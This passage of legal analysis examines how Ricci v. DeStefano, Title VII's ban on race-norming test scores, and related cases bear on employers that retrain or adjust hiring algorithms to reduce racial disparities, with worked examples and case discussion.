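How much of this applies to other corrections depends on what was wrong with New Haven's correction. Richard Primus, a constitutional scholar at the University of Michigan, used the term "the *Ricci* premise" for the idea that a remedy for disparate impact is disparate treatment unless the employer has a defence. He distinguished three readings of it in *The Future of Disparate Impact* (2010).

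On the general reading, the premise covers every race-conscious remedy for a disparate impact, whoever adopts it. A court order to discard the exams would have been as suspect as New Haven's own decision to do so. Primus thought this reading would probably be fatal to disparate impact law, because the law could then hardly ever supply a remedy. For an algorithm, it would mean that an engineer who reweights the training data because of a racial gap is engaging in disparate treatment, which the employer must justify. Barocas and Selbst's argument covers retrained models only if something close to this reading is right. *Reading Ricci*, a critical article in the *UCLA Law Review*, also takes the decision broadly. It argues that the Court favored claims of discrimination against white people over other discrimination claims, and turned the use of fairer job-related tests into disparate treatment.

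On the institutional reading, *Ricci* restricts employers that remedy their own disparate impacts but leaves courts free to order such remedies. An employer that found a disparity in its model could not rerun the selection on its own initiative, but a judge could order it to do so after a trial. This reading would preserve disparate impact law, but it is somewhat at odds with common sense, because the employer would have to wait for rejected applicants to sue before it could do what the law required. It also fits poorly with Kennedy's statement that voluntary compliance is essential to Title VII.

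On the visible-victims reading, the city's mistake was to place the burden of its remedy on identifiable people. The candidates had studied for months under announced rules, and the top scorers lost promotions they could almost count on. Kennedy's opinion offers good support for this reading, since it attributes the injury partly to the candidates' "high, and justified, expectations". An engineer who corrects a model before it scores anyone creates no such losers, but an employer that reruns its selection after scoring does.

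In *Of Visible Race-Consciousness and Institutional Role*, Primus later recast the third reading as a question of how visible the race-conscious part of a remedy is to the public. With an algorithm, the original and revised versions of this reading can lead to different answers. If an employer announces that it has added a penalty for racial disparities to its training procedure, the public knows the remedy is race-conscious, but no one can tell who would have been hired without it. If the employer quietly reruns a ranking instead, the public doesn't know, but the employer has a list of the people who lost out.

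In that later article, Primus judged the fatal reading unlikely to prevail after *Inclusive Communities* (2015), in which the Supreme Court allowed disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. His prediction has been less secure since the Court struck down race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

### How later courts used the test

BNA (2010), a legal news service, reported 17 months after Ricci that the decision had had limited impact, and quoted a Connecticut employment lawyer who had not seen the expected flood of litigation. In 2011, the Second Circuit issued two decisions that give more detail on what the test requires.

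*Brennan* concerned custodians in New York City's schools. The federal government had sued the Board of Education in 1996 over its recruiting and three civil service exams. In a 1993 survey, more than 99% of the permanent custodians were men and 92% were white, although black and Hispanic workers made up about 39% of the qualified labour pool. The board settled in 1999 and gave 63 black, Hispanic, Asian or female workers permanent posts and backdated seniority. Seniority helped decide who could move to a larger, better-paying school and who would be laid off first. White male custodians sued because the backdating moved other people ahead of them.

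The Second Circuit held that the board had to satisfy *Ricci* because it had given benefits to particular people to remedy a past disparate impact. When such an employer acts, there must be a prima facie case against it. The employer must also have a strong basis in evidence that its practice was not job-related, or that it had refused an equally valid and less discriminatory alternative. The remedy must be necessary to avoid or repair the liability. The test turns on the strength of the evidence, not on how much the employer feared a lawsuit, and the employer need not prove that it actually broke the law. The Second Circuit sent the case back to the trial court to apply this test.

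*Briscoe* tested whether *Ricci* also protects an employer from a disparate impact suit. Michael Briscoe, a black firefighter, had taken New Haven's lieutenant exam. Gutman, a professor at the Florida Institute of Technology, notes that Briscoe had the top oral score of the 77 candidates but ranked 24th overall because of his written score. He sued over the 60/40 weighting of the written and oral exams, and said that he would have been promotable under the 30/70 weighting he called the industry norm. The city replied that it could not be liable for using results that the Supreme Court had ordered it to use. It relied on a sentence near the end of Kennedy's opinion, where he wrote that if minority candidates sued over the certified results, the city would escape liability because it had a strong basis for expecting to lose a disparate treatment suit if it had not certified them.

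Chief Judge Jacobs (2011) rejected the defence in *Briscoe v. City of New Haven* and let the suit go ahead. He treated Kennedy's sentence as a passing remark that did not follow from the holding. An employer accused of disparate impact can already defend itself under the statute by proving that its practice is job-related. It is also hard to see how an employer could collect strong evidence that it would later discriminate on purpose. Jacobs did protect the promotions that the *Ricci* plaintiffs had won, and he left open whether Briscoe's claim might fail for other reasons, such as being filed too late. The Federal Bar Association (2012) listed the case under the heading "Reverse Ricci" among notable decisions declining to extend *Ricci*.

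Jacobs also declined to endorse *Brennan*'s long account of the strong-basis test, which he called dicta, meaning remarks that the earlier panel did not need for its decision. *Brennan* is still a useful guide to what a court may ask for, but judges, even in New York, might not follow every part of it.

### The 24 applicants

Suppose the employer with 1,000 applicants scores them all and finds that its cutoff would select 30% of group A and 15% of group B. Because of that gap, it retrains the model and reruns the selection, and 24 places move from group A to group B. The 24 applicants who lose their places sue.

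Under all three of Primus's readings, the employer has to defend itself. It acted because of a racial pattern, it did so without a court order, and anyone who compares the two lists can identify who lost out. Its position is worse than New Haven's in one respect, because 24 people from B now have the jobs in question, whereas nobody else got the promotions that the firefighters lost.

The ratio of 0.5 is easily enough for a prima facie case, and with 1,000 applicants the statistical evidence is much stronger than New Haven's. Under *Ricci*, however, a prima facie case is not enough to justify rerunning the selection. The result depends on what the employer knew about its original model when it did so.

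If a sound study had shown that the model predicted job performance well, and the employer knew of no alternative that did equally well, the 24 should win. The case is less clear if the employer had never validated the model. It could argue that if applicants from B sued, it would have to prove the model was job-related and would lose because it had no study. But New Haven would have carried the same burden, and the Court still faulted it for not looking at evidence that IOS was ready to supply. A judge could rule either way, because IOS had studied the job before writing the test, while a model built from whatever correlates with past ratings may have nothing comparable behind it. Ginsburg's standard would make the most difference here, since serious doubts about an untested model might well amount to good cause.

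The employer is in the strongest position if it has already built a second model that predicts as well as the first with a smaller disparity. Engineers can compare the two on records of past employees held out of the training data. New Haven could show who would have done better under a different weighting, but not that the weighting would choose officers equally well. An employer with such a comparison can show that keeping the first model would have meant refusing a less discriminatory alternative. Even then, the 24 would cite Kennedy's treatment of banding and argue that the employer changed the scoring after seeing the results.

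They could also object to the number of places moved. The employer moved 24 because that is the smallest change that meets the four-fifths guideline, but the guideline does not define liability. If the equally accurate model would have selected 168 people from A and 72 from B, a ratio of 0.64, the evidence would justify moving only 12 places. The employer's only reason for moving the other 12 would be to reach a ratio of 0.8, which looks much more like the racial balancing that Kennedy condemned.

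Under *Brennan*, the employer must have its evidence when it acts, so a comparison of models that it commissions after the 24 have sued comes too late. If its emails from before the rerun discuss only how many people from B to hire, the 24 could argue, as Alito did about New Haven, that its stated reason for the rerun was a pretext.

If the employer keeps the first result instead, applicants from B can sue over the disparity. After *Briscoe*, at least in the Second Circuit, the employer cannot defend itself by arguing that the 24 would have sued if it had changed the result. It would have to prove that its model is job-related. If it has never checked whether the model is job-related, it may be unable to defend either choice.

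## The statutory ban on adjusting test scores by race or sex

Even strong evidence might not protect the employer if it had moved the 24 places by giving group B a lower cutoff. Under section 703(l) of Title VII, which Congress added in 1991, an employer choosing people to hire or promote may not adjust the scores of "employment related tests", use different cutoffs for them or "otherwise alter the results" on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The subsection makes no exception for employers with good reasons. In *Ricci*, Kennedy rejected one of New Haven's proposed alternatives because it would have broken this ban, which suggests that fear of a disparate impact suit is no excuse either.

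### Race-norming on the federal aptitude test

Congress was responding to a federal government practice. The Department of Labor's General Aptitude Test Battery (GATB) had twelve parts, covering reasoning, perception and manual dexterity. According to law professor Jason Bent's *Is Algorithmic Affirmative Action Legal?* (2020), it was the most widely used employment test in the country by the late 1980s. The department had a statistical analysis suggesting the test could help select workers for all 12,000 jobs in the US economy, and it set up a system for referring job-seekers to employers based on their results.

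Referring candidates by raw score would have produced a racial disparity, and probably liability under *Griggs*. The department therefore converted each raw score into a percentile within the candidate's racial group, a practice known as race-norming. A raw score of 300 might put a white candidate at the 45th percentile of white test-takers and a black candidate at the 83rd percentile of black test-takers. Because referrals followed the percentiles, the black candidate went ahead of every white candidate below the 83rd percentile of white test-takers, including those with the same raw score or a higher one.

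Congress prohibited both race-norming and separate cutoffs, which are mathematically equivalent. Let F_g(s) be the share of group g that scores below s. If an employer accepts everyone whose percentile F_g(s) is at least p, it accepts everyone in group g whose raw score is at least F_g⁻¹(p), a cutoff that differs from group to group.

President George H. W. Bush vetoed a civil rights bill in 1990 because he thought it would lead employers to hire by quota. The bill did not prohibit race-norming, and some people believed employers would have had to race-norm to comply. In 1991 Senator Alan Simpson introduced a bill to ban adjusting the results of "ability tests". It would also have stopped plaintiffs from winning a disparate impact case by showing that an employer could have adjusted its scores by race. Simpson's bill died in committee, but a bipartisan compromise that September included a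 similar ban, which became section 703(l). The final text refers to "employment related tests", which sounds broader than Simpson's phrase.

### Bands and separate lists

Chicago's fire department grouped its promotion exam scores into bands and treated all scores in a band as equal, so a black candidate who scored 92 could tie with a white candidate who scored 93. Richard Temple, one of the white firefighters who sued the city, argued that this was race-norming. No appeals court had decided the question. In *Chicago Firefighters Local 2 v. City of Chicago*, Judge Posner (2001) held that banding is not in itself race-norming.

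Posner considered banding an ordinary way to remove meaningless distinctions between scores. A school that marks a 200-question exam out of 100 has to give a student with 199 right answers the same mark as a student with either 200 or 198. Banding also doesn't reliably favour one group. When a school changes from numbers to letter grades, a student with 90 gains by sharing an A with a student who got 100, while a student with 89 drops to the level of the weakest B.

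He contrasted this with adding ten points to every black candidate's score, which would be unlawful even if the employer believed that black candidates with those lower scores could do the job equally well. He added a qualification, which Kennedy later relied on in *Ricci*, that banding is also race-norming if an employer adopts it "in order to make lower black scores seem higher". So a rounding rule that treats every candidate alike can still break the ban if the employer chose it for a racial purpose, which gives some support to Barocas and Selbst's second premise.

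Under a 1980 consent decree (a court-approved settlement), the city of Shreveport, Louisiana, aimed to fill at least half of its firefighter vacancies with qualified black applicants and at least 15% with qualified women. Applicants had to score at least 75 on a civil service exam. The city then ranked those who passed by score on three separate lists, for white men, black men and women, and took equal numbers of white and black men from the top of their lists. Nearly all the women who passed advanced because there were so few of them.

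In *Dean v. City of Shreveport*, the city argued that its only cutoff was the pass mark of 75. Judge DeMoss (2006) replied that the city had also used the scores to decide who went on to the interviews and agility test, and that the separate lists had the practical effect of separate cutoffs. Shreveport admitted that it had excluded all black applicants until 1974, and in 1980 only 10 of its 270 firefighters were black. DeMoss accepted that this had justified a race-conscious remedy in 1980, and he sent the constitutional claim back for more evidence about whether the remedy was still justified when the plaintiffs applied. But he held that the process violated section 703(l) even if it turned out to be valid affirmative action. His discussion of the ban does not mention section 116 of the 1991 Act, which says that the Act's amendments do not affect affirmative action that is "in accordance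 with the law".

### Thirty push-ups or fourteen

Courts have been more lenient about fitness tests with different standards for men and women. To graduate from the FBI's academy, men had to do at least 30 push-ups and women at least 14. Jay Bauer failed the test five times, the last time by one push-up. He sued under Title VII's general ban on sex discrimination and under section 703(l), whose ban on "different cutoff scores" seems clearly to cover the FBI's standards. The trial judge agreed with him on both claims.

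In *Bauer v. Lynch*, Judge King (2016) nevertheless set the judgment aside. The FBI had tested 258 men and 64 women in 2003 and set each minimum at one standard deviation below the average for that sex. About 84% of both the men and the women met the push-up standard. King reasoned that equally fit men and women perform differently, so different minimums can represent the same level of fitness. An employer may use different minimums for men and women if they reflect physiological differences and impose an equal burden on both sexes.

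King did not analyse section 703(l) separately. The government's lawyers, Gershengorn, Mizer and colleagues, acknowledged this in *Brief for the Respondent in Opposition*, which asked the Supreme Court not to take the case. They argued that his reasoning applies to the ban anyway, because the relevant score is the level of fitness and push-ups only measure it. They said *Dean* was different because Shreveport had advanced people who did worse on the exam. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, and the trial court, the Eastern District of Virginia, then ruled for the FBI in *Bauer v. Sessions*. It noted that among more than 6,000 trainees between 2004 and 2012, about 99% of each sex had passed.

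The FBI's method closely resembles the one Congress banned, since it also compares people with their own group and passes about the same share of each. Bauer objected that the men in the 2003 study might have been unusually fit, in which case the standard would require men to be fitter, relative to their own sex, than women. The court answered that such an error would eventually have produced unequal pass rates. But if later recruits resembled those in the study, men and women would have kept passing at equal rates despite the error.

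An employer might make the same argument for a hiring model, that a score of 60 from group B represents the same ability as a score of 70 from group A. Posner's ten-point example seems to exclude this argument for race. For sex, King's rule covers physical fitness and physiological differences, so an employer would struggle to apply it to a gap in predicted sales or length of service.

### Whether a model's score is a test

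Congress did not define "employment related tests", and Bent argues that the phrase does not cover machine-learning models. The main provisions of Title VII use the much broader term "employment practice", and the Americans with Disabilities Act, passed a year before the ban, refers to "qualification standards, employment tests or other selection criteria". Congress evidently could have written a ban that covered more than tests if it had wanted to. The 1991 debates were about the GATB and similar exams, and nobody had complex learned models in mind.

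Bent illustrates the distinction with an employer that has a valid affirmative action plan and interviews white applicants with a high-school grade average of at least 3.0 and minority applicants with at least 2.75. The employer uses different cutoffs, but Bent considers a grade average a hiring criterion, not a test. He takes the same view of a model that predicts success from observed facts about applicants.

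His argument from the text is better than his argument from history. In *Bostock v. Clayton County*, decided the same year, the Supreme Court held that Title VII's words apply even in situations its drafters did not anticipate. The history is also less clear-cut than he suggests. The EEOC official whose remarks Simpson put before the Senate had complained about adjusted scores on both aptitude tests and a sample of actual work. In *Bauer*, the government argued about what counts as a cutoff, not about whether push-ups are a test.

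In ordinary usage, a test gives a person questions or tasks and evaluates the response. The GATB, Shreveport's exam and the FBI's push-ups all did this. A model that uses old job histories and school records does not, because the applicant has answered nothing. Bent's reading is most persuasive for that kind of model. It is much weaker for software that scores an online questionnaire, a timed game or a recorded interview, because an exam is still an exam when a model marks it instead of a person. Many products will combine answers with records. Shreveport added points for military service and paramedic training to its exam scores before ranking applicants, and DeMoss still treated the ranking as one of exam scores, so adding a few facts from a résumé probably does not take a score outside the ban.

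A functional argument also weighs against Bent. The GATB produced a score that officials used to rank people for jobs, and a hiring model does the same. A judge who thinks Congress objected to ranking people differently by race may not care whether the score came from a pencil-and-paper exam or a database.

Even if Bent is right, an employer may not simply set a cutoff for each race, because the general prohibition on disparate treatment still applies. The employer in his grade-average example therefore still needs its affirmative action plan. In practice, his reading would let employers use defences that would be unavailable under *Dean*.

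### The ban and the thousand applicants

If the ban does apply to the employer's model, its effect depends on how the employer moves places from group A to group B.

| Correction | Does section 703(l) forbid it? |
|---|---|
| Separate cutoffs that select 26% of A and 21% of B | Yes, expressly |
| Ranking within each group and taking the top 24% of each (144 and 96 people) | Yes, this is race-norming |
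| Adding points to every score in group B | Yes, on Posner's reasoning |
| One minimum score, then a separate ranked list for each group | Yes, as in *Dean* |
| Weighting the same facts differently for A and B | Very probably |
| Rounding everybody's scores into bands | Only if the purpose is to raise B's scores |
| Retraining with a disparity penalty, then using one cutoff | Probably not before anyone has a score; arguable afterwards |
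| Collecting more examples, or dropping commuting distance | Probably not before anyone has a score; arguable afterwards |

Bent concludes that a city could not weight the two parts of a firefighter test differently by race, even with sound evidence that the written part predicts success for white firefighters and the field part predicts it for the others. The ban would therefore cover different weights as well as different cutoffs, even when an employer is trying to predict each group's performance more accurately.

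When an employer retrains a model with a penalty, nobody's score depends on their own race. If the employer does this before scoring anyone, there are no results to alter. If it retrains after seeing the first model's results, the 24 people who lose out can rely on Posner's qualification about banding. The employer would reply that it made a new measurement and did not change the old scores.

### Banding by uncertainty

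Salem, Desai and Gupta (2022), in *Don't let Ricci v. DeStefano Hold You Back*, propose a correction that builds on the legality of banding and starts from the errors in candidates' scores. They object to the common industry practice of choosing a shortlist to satisfy the four-fifths guideline, because it ignores how good the candidates are and does not address those errors.

The employer first asks which scores it can compare. Suppose two white men, Adam and John, score 90% and 83%, and Tia, a Latina, scores 85%. If the evaluation is biased to about the same degree within each group, the employer can say that Adam did better than John. It cannot confidently rank Tia against either man, because it does not know how much of the difference in scores comes from the bias.

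It then keeps only the comparisons considered reliable, which leaves a partial order, meaning a ranking in which some pairs are unranked. Banding can work the same way. With a band of width w, the employer ranks one applicant above another only if their scores differ by more than w, and otherwise treats them as tied.

Finally, the employer makes a selection that respects the order. It cannot prefer John to Adam, but it can choose Tia before or after either of them. The order does not determine Tia's place, so the employer needs another rule, such as interviewing everyone who is tied or drawing lots.

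Salem and colleagues think a single allowance for each group is too crude. If Tia comes from a poor family and May, another Latina candidate, does not, the same score may mean something different for each. They want to estimate the uncertainty in each individual's evaluation, an approach they think also fits Title VII's concern with individuals. But they acknowledge that assumptions about bias are hard to check, because nobody learns how well a rejected candidate would have done.

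The legal risk depends on why the employer is uncertain about the scores. If the only reason it cannot rank Adam above Tia is that they belong to different groups, it has discounted his five-point lead on the basis of race or sex, which looks like Posner's ten-point bonus in another form. An allowance based on family income or the test's known measurement error is much safer because it does not use race or sex to decide whose scores to doubt.

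Used that way, it may not reduce the disparity much. Suppose 200 of the thousand applicants, 155 from A and 45 from B, are clearly above the rest, and another 100, 60 from A and 40 from B, are tied for the last 40 places. A lottery would give about 24 of those places to A and 16 to B, for totals of 179 and 61, almost exactly what the single cutoff produced. To reach 156 and 84, the employer would have to give 39 of the 40 places to B, and it could hardly claim to be breaking ties without regard to race.

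Treating a wide range of scores as equal can also create liability for disparate impact. Chicago set a cutoff of 89 on an entry exam for firefighters and chose at random among those above it. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's case summary, *Lewis v. City of Chicago*, reports that the trial judge found no statistical basis for the cutoff and held the city liable. According to Justia's *Lewis v. City of Chicago* (2011), the appeals court held that each random batch of hires repeated the disparate impact, whereas hiring the highest scorers first might have served a business necessity. An employer that uses bands should therefore be able to show that the scores within a band are equivalent and that the band's lower edge is related to job performance.

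### Credit and housing

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act prohibit discrimination in general terms, and neither has a counterpart to section 703(l), which deals specifically with test scores. Lenders still have little more freedom to adjust scores, because Regulation B, which implements the credit statute, bars them from considering race or sex in any system for evaluating creditworthiness, apart from specified exceptions. That rule would apply to a lender that set a separate cutoff for each race. A landlord who did the same with tenant-screening scores would be open to a claim of disparate treatment under the Fair Housing Act.

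## Redesigning a procedure before use and changing its results afterwards

The timing of a correction matters under section 703(l), and it is also the most direct way to test Barocas and Selbst's second premise, that changing outcomes because of a known disparity is disparate treatment. If a correction is disparate treatment only when it upsets existing results, an engineer can lawfully correct most models for future applicants.

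### What Kennedy allowed

The distinction comes from a short passage in *Ricci*. Kennedy wrote that Title VII lets an employer consider, "before administering a test or practice, how to design that test or practice" so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. He added that once an employer has established a process and made its criteria clear, it may not "invalidate the test results" and so upset an employee's "legitimate expectation not to be judged on the basis of race".

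The permission probably covers a hiring model because it applies to a "test or practice", even if, as Bent argues, a model is not a test. But the two sentences don't cover every employer. The permission ends when the employer administers the procedure, while the limit applies to an employer that has also made its criteria clear. Neither covers a company that scores applicants with a model and never tells them how it works. Kennedy had no reason to think about such a company, because New Haven had administered its test and made its criteria clear.

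Kennedy's last phrase is also ambiguous. It could refer to the expectation of being promoted under the rules, which only people who know the rules can have, or to the expectation of not being judged by race, which everyone can have, including an applicant who knows nothing about the procedure. The later dispute depends largely on which expectation he was protecting.

### Whether an audit comes too late

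In *Accountable Algorithms*, Kroll, Huey, Barocas and colleagues (2017) urged designers to build nondiscrimination into an algorithm from the start, partly because *Ricci* might prevent them from adding it later. They wrote that the law may bar users of algorithms from "revising processes" after the fact, and also that "correcting those results after the fact" would lead a court to the same analysis as New Haven's rejection of its exam. The claim about results is narrower and easier to defend, because a revised process might apply only to people who have not yet been scored. Barocas had already made the broader claim with Selbst, writing that once an employer has begun hiring with a model, it needs a strong basis in evidence for any corrective action.

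In *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, Kim (2017) replied with the example of a call centre that receives thousands of applications a month. Its software combines an online questionnaire with data bought from brokers and passes the top 10% of applicants to a recruiter. After several months the company notices that the software disproportionately screens out racial minorities, finds that some of the data are skewing the results without justification, and changes the model. Kim thinks *Ricci* allows this change. The strong-basis test is a defence to disparate treatment, so an employer needs it only if it has treated someone differently because of race. In her view New Haven had done so, because it disappointed candidates who had prepared under announced rules. This is Primus's visible-victims reading of the case. A private employer can usually change its criteria as it likes, and the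 call centre's applicants had not relied on the old formula because they had never seen it.

Kim also argued in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work* that an employer ordinarily has wide discretion to replace one selection method with another. If Barocas and Selbst were right, the employer would lose that discretion as soon as it learned that its method had a disparate impact, and the law would preserve the practices that disparate impact doctrine exists to remove. Kennedy condemned New Haven for discarding one set of results, but he did not require the city to use them for later promotions. Kim's argument is hard to answer, and Barocas and Selbst's sentence about corrective action is too broad.

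But Kim also went too far in writing that disparate treatment occurs only when an employer disrupts employees' "legitimate entitlements", because ordinary hiring discrimination requires no entitlement. A shop that rejects a black applicant because of his race is liable to him even if he knew nothing about how it chose its staff. An employer that redesigned its model to exclude future black applicants would be liable to them too, however early it acted. Title VII protects white applicants in the same words, so acting early cannot be a complete defence. The employer also needs an acceptable purpose, which Kennedy described as a fair opportunity for all.

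In *Race-Aware Algorithms*, Kim relies more on purpose. She argues that an employer that removes an unjustified obstacle changes the procedure for everybody and makes no decision about an individual because of race. Separately, she doubts that the redesign causes any later rejection. If an applicant complains that the new model reduced his chances, Kim answers that he is assuming his old chances were fair. That answer works well if the employer has found a fault in the old model, but much less well if the model was accurate and the only complaint about it was the disparity.

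### Recruitment drives, expired lists and a 25-part exam

In *Duffy v. Wolle*, an employer advertised a post nationally to attract a diverse field, then chose a woman over a man who had hoped for promotion. *Race-Aware Algorithms* recounts that the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that having to compete against more qualified people is not a harm the law recognises. Nothing suggested that the employer based its final choice on anything but qualifications. *Duffy* supports Kim's argument, but the employer there changed only who applied, whereas retraining a model changes how applicants are judged.

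*Maraschiello v. City of Buffalo Police Department* (2013) is closer. Maraschiello, a white officer, had the top score on Buffalo's 2006 promotion exam, but there was no vacancy for most of the time the resulting list was valid. An expert had told the city the exam rested on a 30-year-old analysis of the job, and the city knew of civil rights suits over similar exams. A post opened in 2008 while the city was giving a revised exam, which Maraschiello chose not to take. The city let the old list expire and promoted another white man from the new one. According to Kim, the Second Circuit found no race-based adverse action, even if the city had partly wanted more racially balanced results. Buffalo's problem was "with the test itself, rather than with a particular set of results".

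In *Carroll v. City of Mount Vernon* (2010), a white firefighter stood near the top of a promotion list. The city delayed filling a post while its lawyers considered complaints from minority firefighters, and the list expired during the delay. He ranked sixteenth on the new list, too low for the next vacancies. A federal trial judge in New York rejected his claim, reasoning that employers should be free to examine their own practices without violating Title VII. The Second Circuit affirmed.

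Both men already had a score and a high rank, so the cases show that a good score does not by itself give anyone a right to promotion. But in both cases the list ran out, and Buffalo had spent more than a year preparing to revise its exam, for a reason that would have made sense even without a racial disparity. An employer that retrains its model immediately after finding a racial disparity can't rely on similar facts.

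A later Supreme Court decision has also weakened part of the reasoning in *Maraschiello*. The Second Circuit reasoned that updating an exam does not put a candidate at a "materially significant disadvantage". But in *Muldrow v. City of St. Louis* (2024), the Supreme Court held that an employee challenging a transfer under Title VII must show some harm, which need not be significant. A candidate who loses first place on a list should find it easier to meet that standard, although he must still prove that he lost it because of race.

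*Hayden v. County of Nassau* (1999) may be the most useful decision for engineers, though it came ten years before *Ricci*. Nassau County had agreed with the Justice Department to develop a police entrance exam with less adverse impact than its earlier ones. It gave more than 25,000 candidates a 25-part exam and chose the nine parts that would count only after they had taken it. It looked for a combination that predicted serving officers' performance and had a smaller racial disparity. The Second Circuit held that this was race-conscious but not a racial classification, because the county scored every candidate in the same way. It rejected a claim of race-norming for the same reason.

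Nassau's approach closely resembles choosing between two models after the applications have come in. How much of *Hayden* survives *Ricci* is uncertain, since the trial judge in *Ricci* relied on it when she ruled for New Haven. The two cases can be reconciled because Nassau had no final ranking to throw away when it chose the nine parts, whereas New Haven had a list and refused to use it. Nassau was also acting under a court-approved settlement.

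In most of the decisions against employers, the employer had changed someone's place on an existing list. New Haven cancelled the list, and in *Brennan* the New York City school board moved particular custodians up the seniority order. No court had ruled on a race-conscious correction to an algorithm when *Race-Aware Algorithms* appeared in 2022, so both sides were reasoning from cases about exams and seniority lists.

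### Correcting the data

Kim's clearest examples of lawful correction all take place before the model scores an applicant. In one, an employer discovers that supervisors have consistently rated black employees below equally productive colleagues and removes the ratings from the training data. White applicants may do less well under the new model, but Kim argues that they were never entitled to an advantage from biased ratings.

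Her example is easy because the employer has productivity records and can show that the ratings are wrong. The employer that worried Barocas and Selbst has only the ratings. If it deletes them, it has nothing to predict, and if it raises them by guesswork, it is inventing data. It could start measuring performance better, but it would have to wait for the new records.

Her second example is oversampling. Suppose an employer's records cover 900 past employees from group A and 100 from group B. Training minimises a weighted sum of errors:

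L(θ) = Σ wᵢ · ℓᵢ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ(θ) is the model's error on employee i and wᵢ is that employee's weight. If every weight is 1, group B makes up a tenth of the total, and the procedure will fit B poorly if that slightly improves the fit for A. Giving each employee in B a weight of 9 makes the two groups count equally. Engineers can get a similar effect by collecting more records from B or duplicating the ones they have, although Kroll and colleagues warn against fitting a model too closely to unrepresentative data.

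Reweighting should help the model recognise good workers in B, but it does not guarantee that B gets more places. B would get fewer if the old model had overrated its applicants. This uncertainty helps the employer legally, because it is difficult to call a step a racial preference when nobody knew in advance which group would gain. Kim adds that Kennedy seemed to approve of New Haven's oversampling of minority firefighters when it designed its exam. This is weak support, because nobody in the case was challenging the oversampling.

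The legal scholar Ignacio Cofone would go further and modify the training data specifically to prevent a disparate impact. *Race-Aware Algorithms* reports that he considers this lawful if the model cannot see the protected attribute when it makes predictions. Much depends on what the engineer modifies. Replacing a false rating with an accurate one corrects the data. But an engineer who relabels employees from group B who left after three months as long-serving, to bring the groups' averages together, makes true records false. That is a score adjustment made earlier in the process, and Scalia's remark in *Ricci* about discrimination "one step up the chain" would describe it well.

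### Correcting the target

The third example, which Kim takes from health care, is a change in what the model predicts. Obermeyer, Powers, Vogeli and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm Used to Manage the Health of Populations*, studied commercial software that picked out patients for extra medical help. Its designers used the cost of a patient's care as a stand-in for the patient's need for it. Black patients used less care than equally sick white patients, so their scores understated their needs. At the score that triggered automatic enrolment, black patients had 26.3% more chronic conditions than white patients, about 4.8 compared with 3.8.

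Obermeyer and colleagues then trained models on different targets. Black patients made up 14.1% of the highest-risk group when the model predicted total cost, and 26.7% when it predicted the number of active chronic conditions. This change did not require giving patients extra points for being black, and *Race-Aware Algorithms* notes that the new model was also highly predictive.

They also simulated removing the gap in health at the cutoff altogether, by replacing healthier white patients above it with sicker black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally sick. This raised the black share of those enrolled from 17.7% to 46.5%. An employer that did the equivalent would be changing results by race and would take on the legal risk of doing so. Changing the target achieved less, but it could be justified without mentioning race, on the grounds that a programme for sick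 people should measure sickness.

Employers will not always have such a clear justification. Sales and length of service may both be sensible measures of a good employee, and an employer might choose length of service only because it produces a smaller racial gap. *Race-Aware Algorithms* treats this kind of choice as clearly lawful, because the employer makes no decision about any individual based on race. Under Kennedy's passage, that seems right if the employer chooses the measure before scoring anyone. The EEOC's guidelines on equally valid procedures also support this conclusion.

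### When there is no clear "before"

Unlike a promotion exam, which takes place on a particular day, a model may change every week. Suppose the call centre retrains its model each Sunday and uses it to score that week's applicants once. Each version is new to the people it scores, so if the employer notices a disparity on Friday, Kennedy's passage appears to allow it to correct the model on Sunday.

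Suppose the software does this automatically. It increases the penalty on disparities whenever the previous week's ratio of selection rates fell below 0.8 and reduces it whenever the ratio was higher. The employer never changes anyone's result, but over a year it steers its hiring towards a fixed racial ratio. A judge who looked only at timing would approve all 52 versions, while one who looked at the whole year might see the racial balancing that Kennedy condemned. Raghavan and Kim (2026), in *Limitations of Four Fifths Rule*, point to a mismatch behind this problem. Courts apply statistical tests to past results to decide whether a practice deserves further scrutiny, but developers use the same tests in advance as a goal for the model to meet.

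If the employer reruns its selection before telling anyone the results, the 24 applicants from group A who lose their places have a weak case on Kim's reading of *Ricci*, since they did not study for anything or hear that they had succeeded. But New Haven had not told candidates their results either, and it still lost. Frank Ricci addressed the board before he knew whether he had passed. And if Kennedy was protecting everyone's expectation not to be judged by race, the 24 do not need to have relied on anything to object that the employer took them off its list because the list had too few people from B.

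*Algorithmic Fairness* (2022), a law review article, treats a correction as two decisions, rejecting the old process and adopting a new one, with different legal requirements for each. New Haven made only the first decision. An employer that reruns its selection makes both, so it may still have to defend throwing out the first model's results even if it has an excellent case for the second model. *Hayden* suggests that an employer could avoid having results to throw out by comparing the groups' selection rates under several models and choosing one before ranking the applicants by name. It is unclear whether a court would accept this as designing a procedure rather than changing its results. Comparing the models on last year's applicants would be safer.

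A third difficulty arises when a vendor updates its model during a hiring round. Suppose the vendor has seen racial disparities in other customers' results and releases a corrected version after an employer has scored 600 of its 1,000 applicants. If the employer keeps those 600 scores, applicants for the same jobs will be measured on two scales. Rescoring the 600 would change existing results, but the employer would have a reason unrelated to race, which is to measure everyone the same way. If the employer had never looked at its own results by race, a plaintiff would struggle to show that it acted because of them, unless a court attributed the vendor's motive to the employer.

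The employer's position is much worse if it saw the disparity in its own results first and then asked for the update. Having planned the change beforehand helps, as it did in *Maraschiello*. An employer with doubts could pause the round to take advice, as Mount Vernon did. But if it cancelled the round because of the racial gap and invited everyone to apply again, it would be doing almost exactly what New Haven did.

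Correction is even harder once the new employees have started work. Kim, who defends nearly every prospective change, accepts that an employer might not be allowed to dismiss an employee solely because a biased model selected them.

### Audits before use

Barocas and Selbst gave little weight to their concession about early correction because they thought industry could not bear a general duty to audit models in advance. A year later, *Accountable Algorithms*, which Barocas co-wrote, called nondiscriminatory design "the safest path". By 2022, according to *Race-Aware Algorithms*, several vendors of screening tools were advertising that they used racial data in training but withheld it from the finished model.

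New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using an automated hiring tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the previous year and the employer has published a summary of the audit. The audit compares selection or scoring rates by sex and by race. The law does not require anyone to correct a disparity, but the yearly audit lets employers find one and change the model for later applicants. In California, regulations in force since October 2025 make evidence of anti-bias testing, or the lack of it, relevant when an employer defends a discrimination claim.

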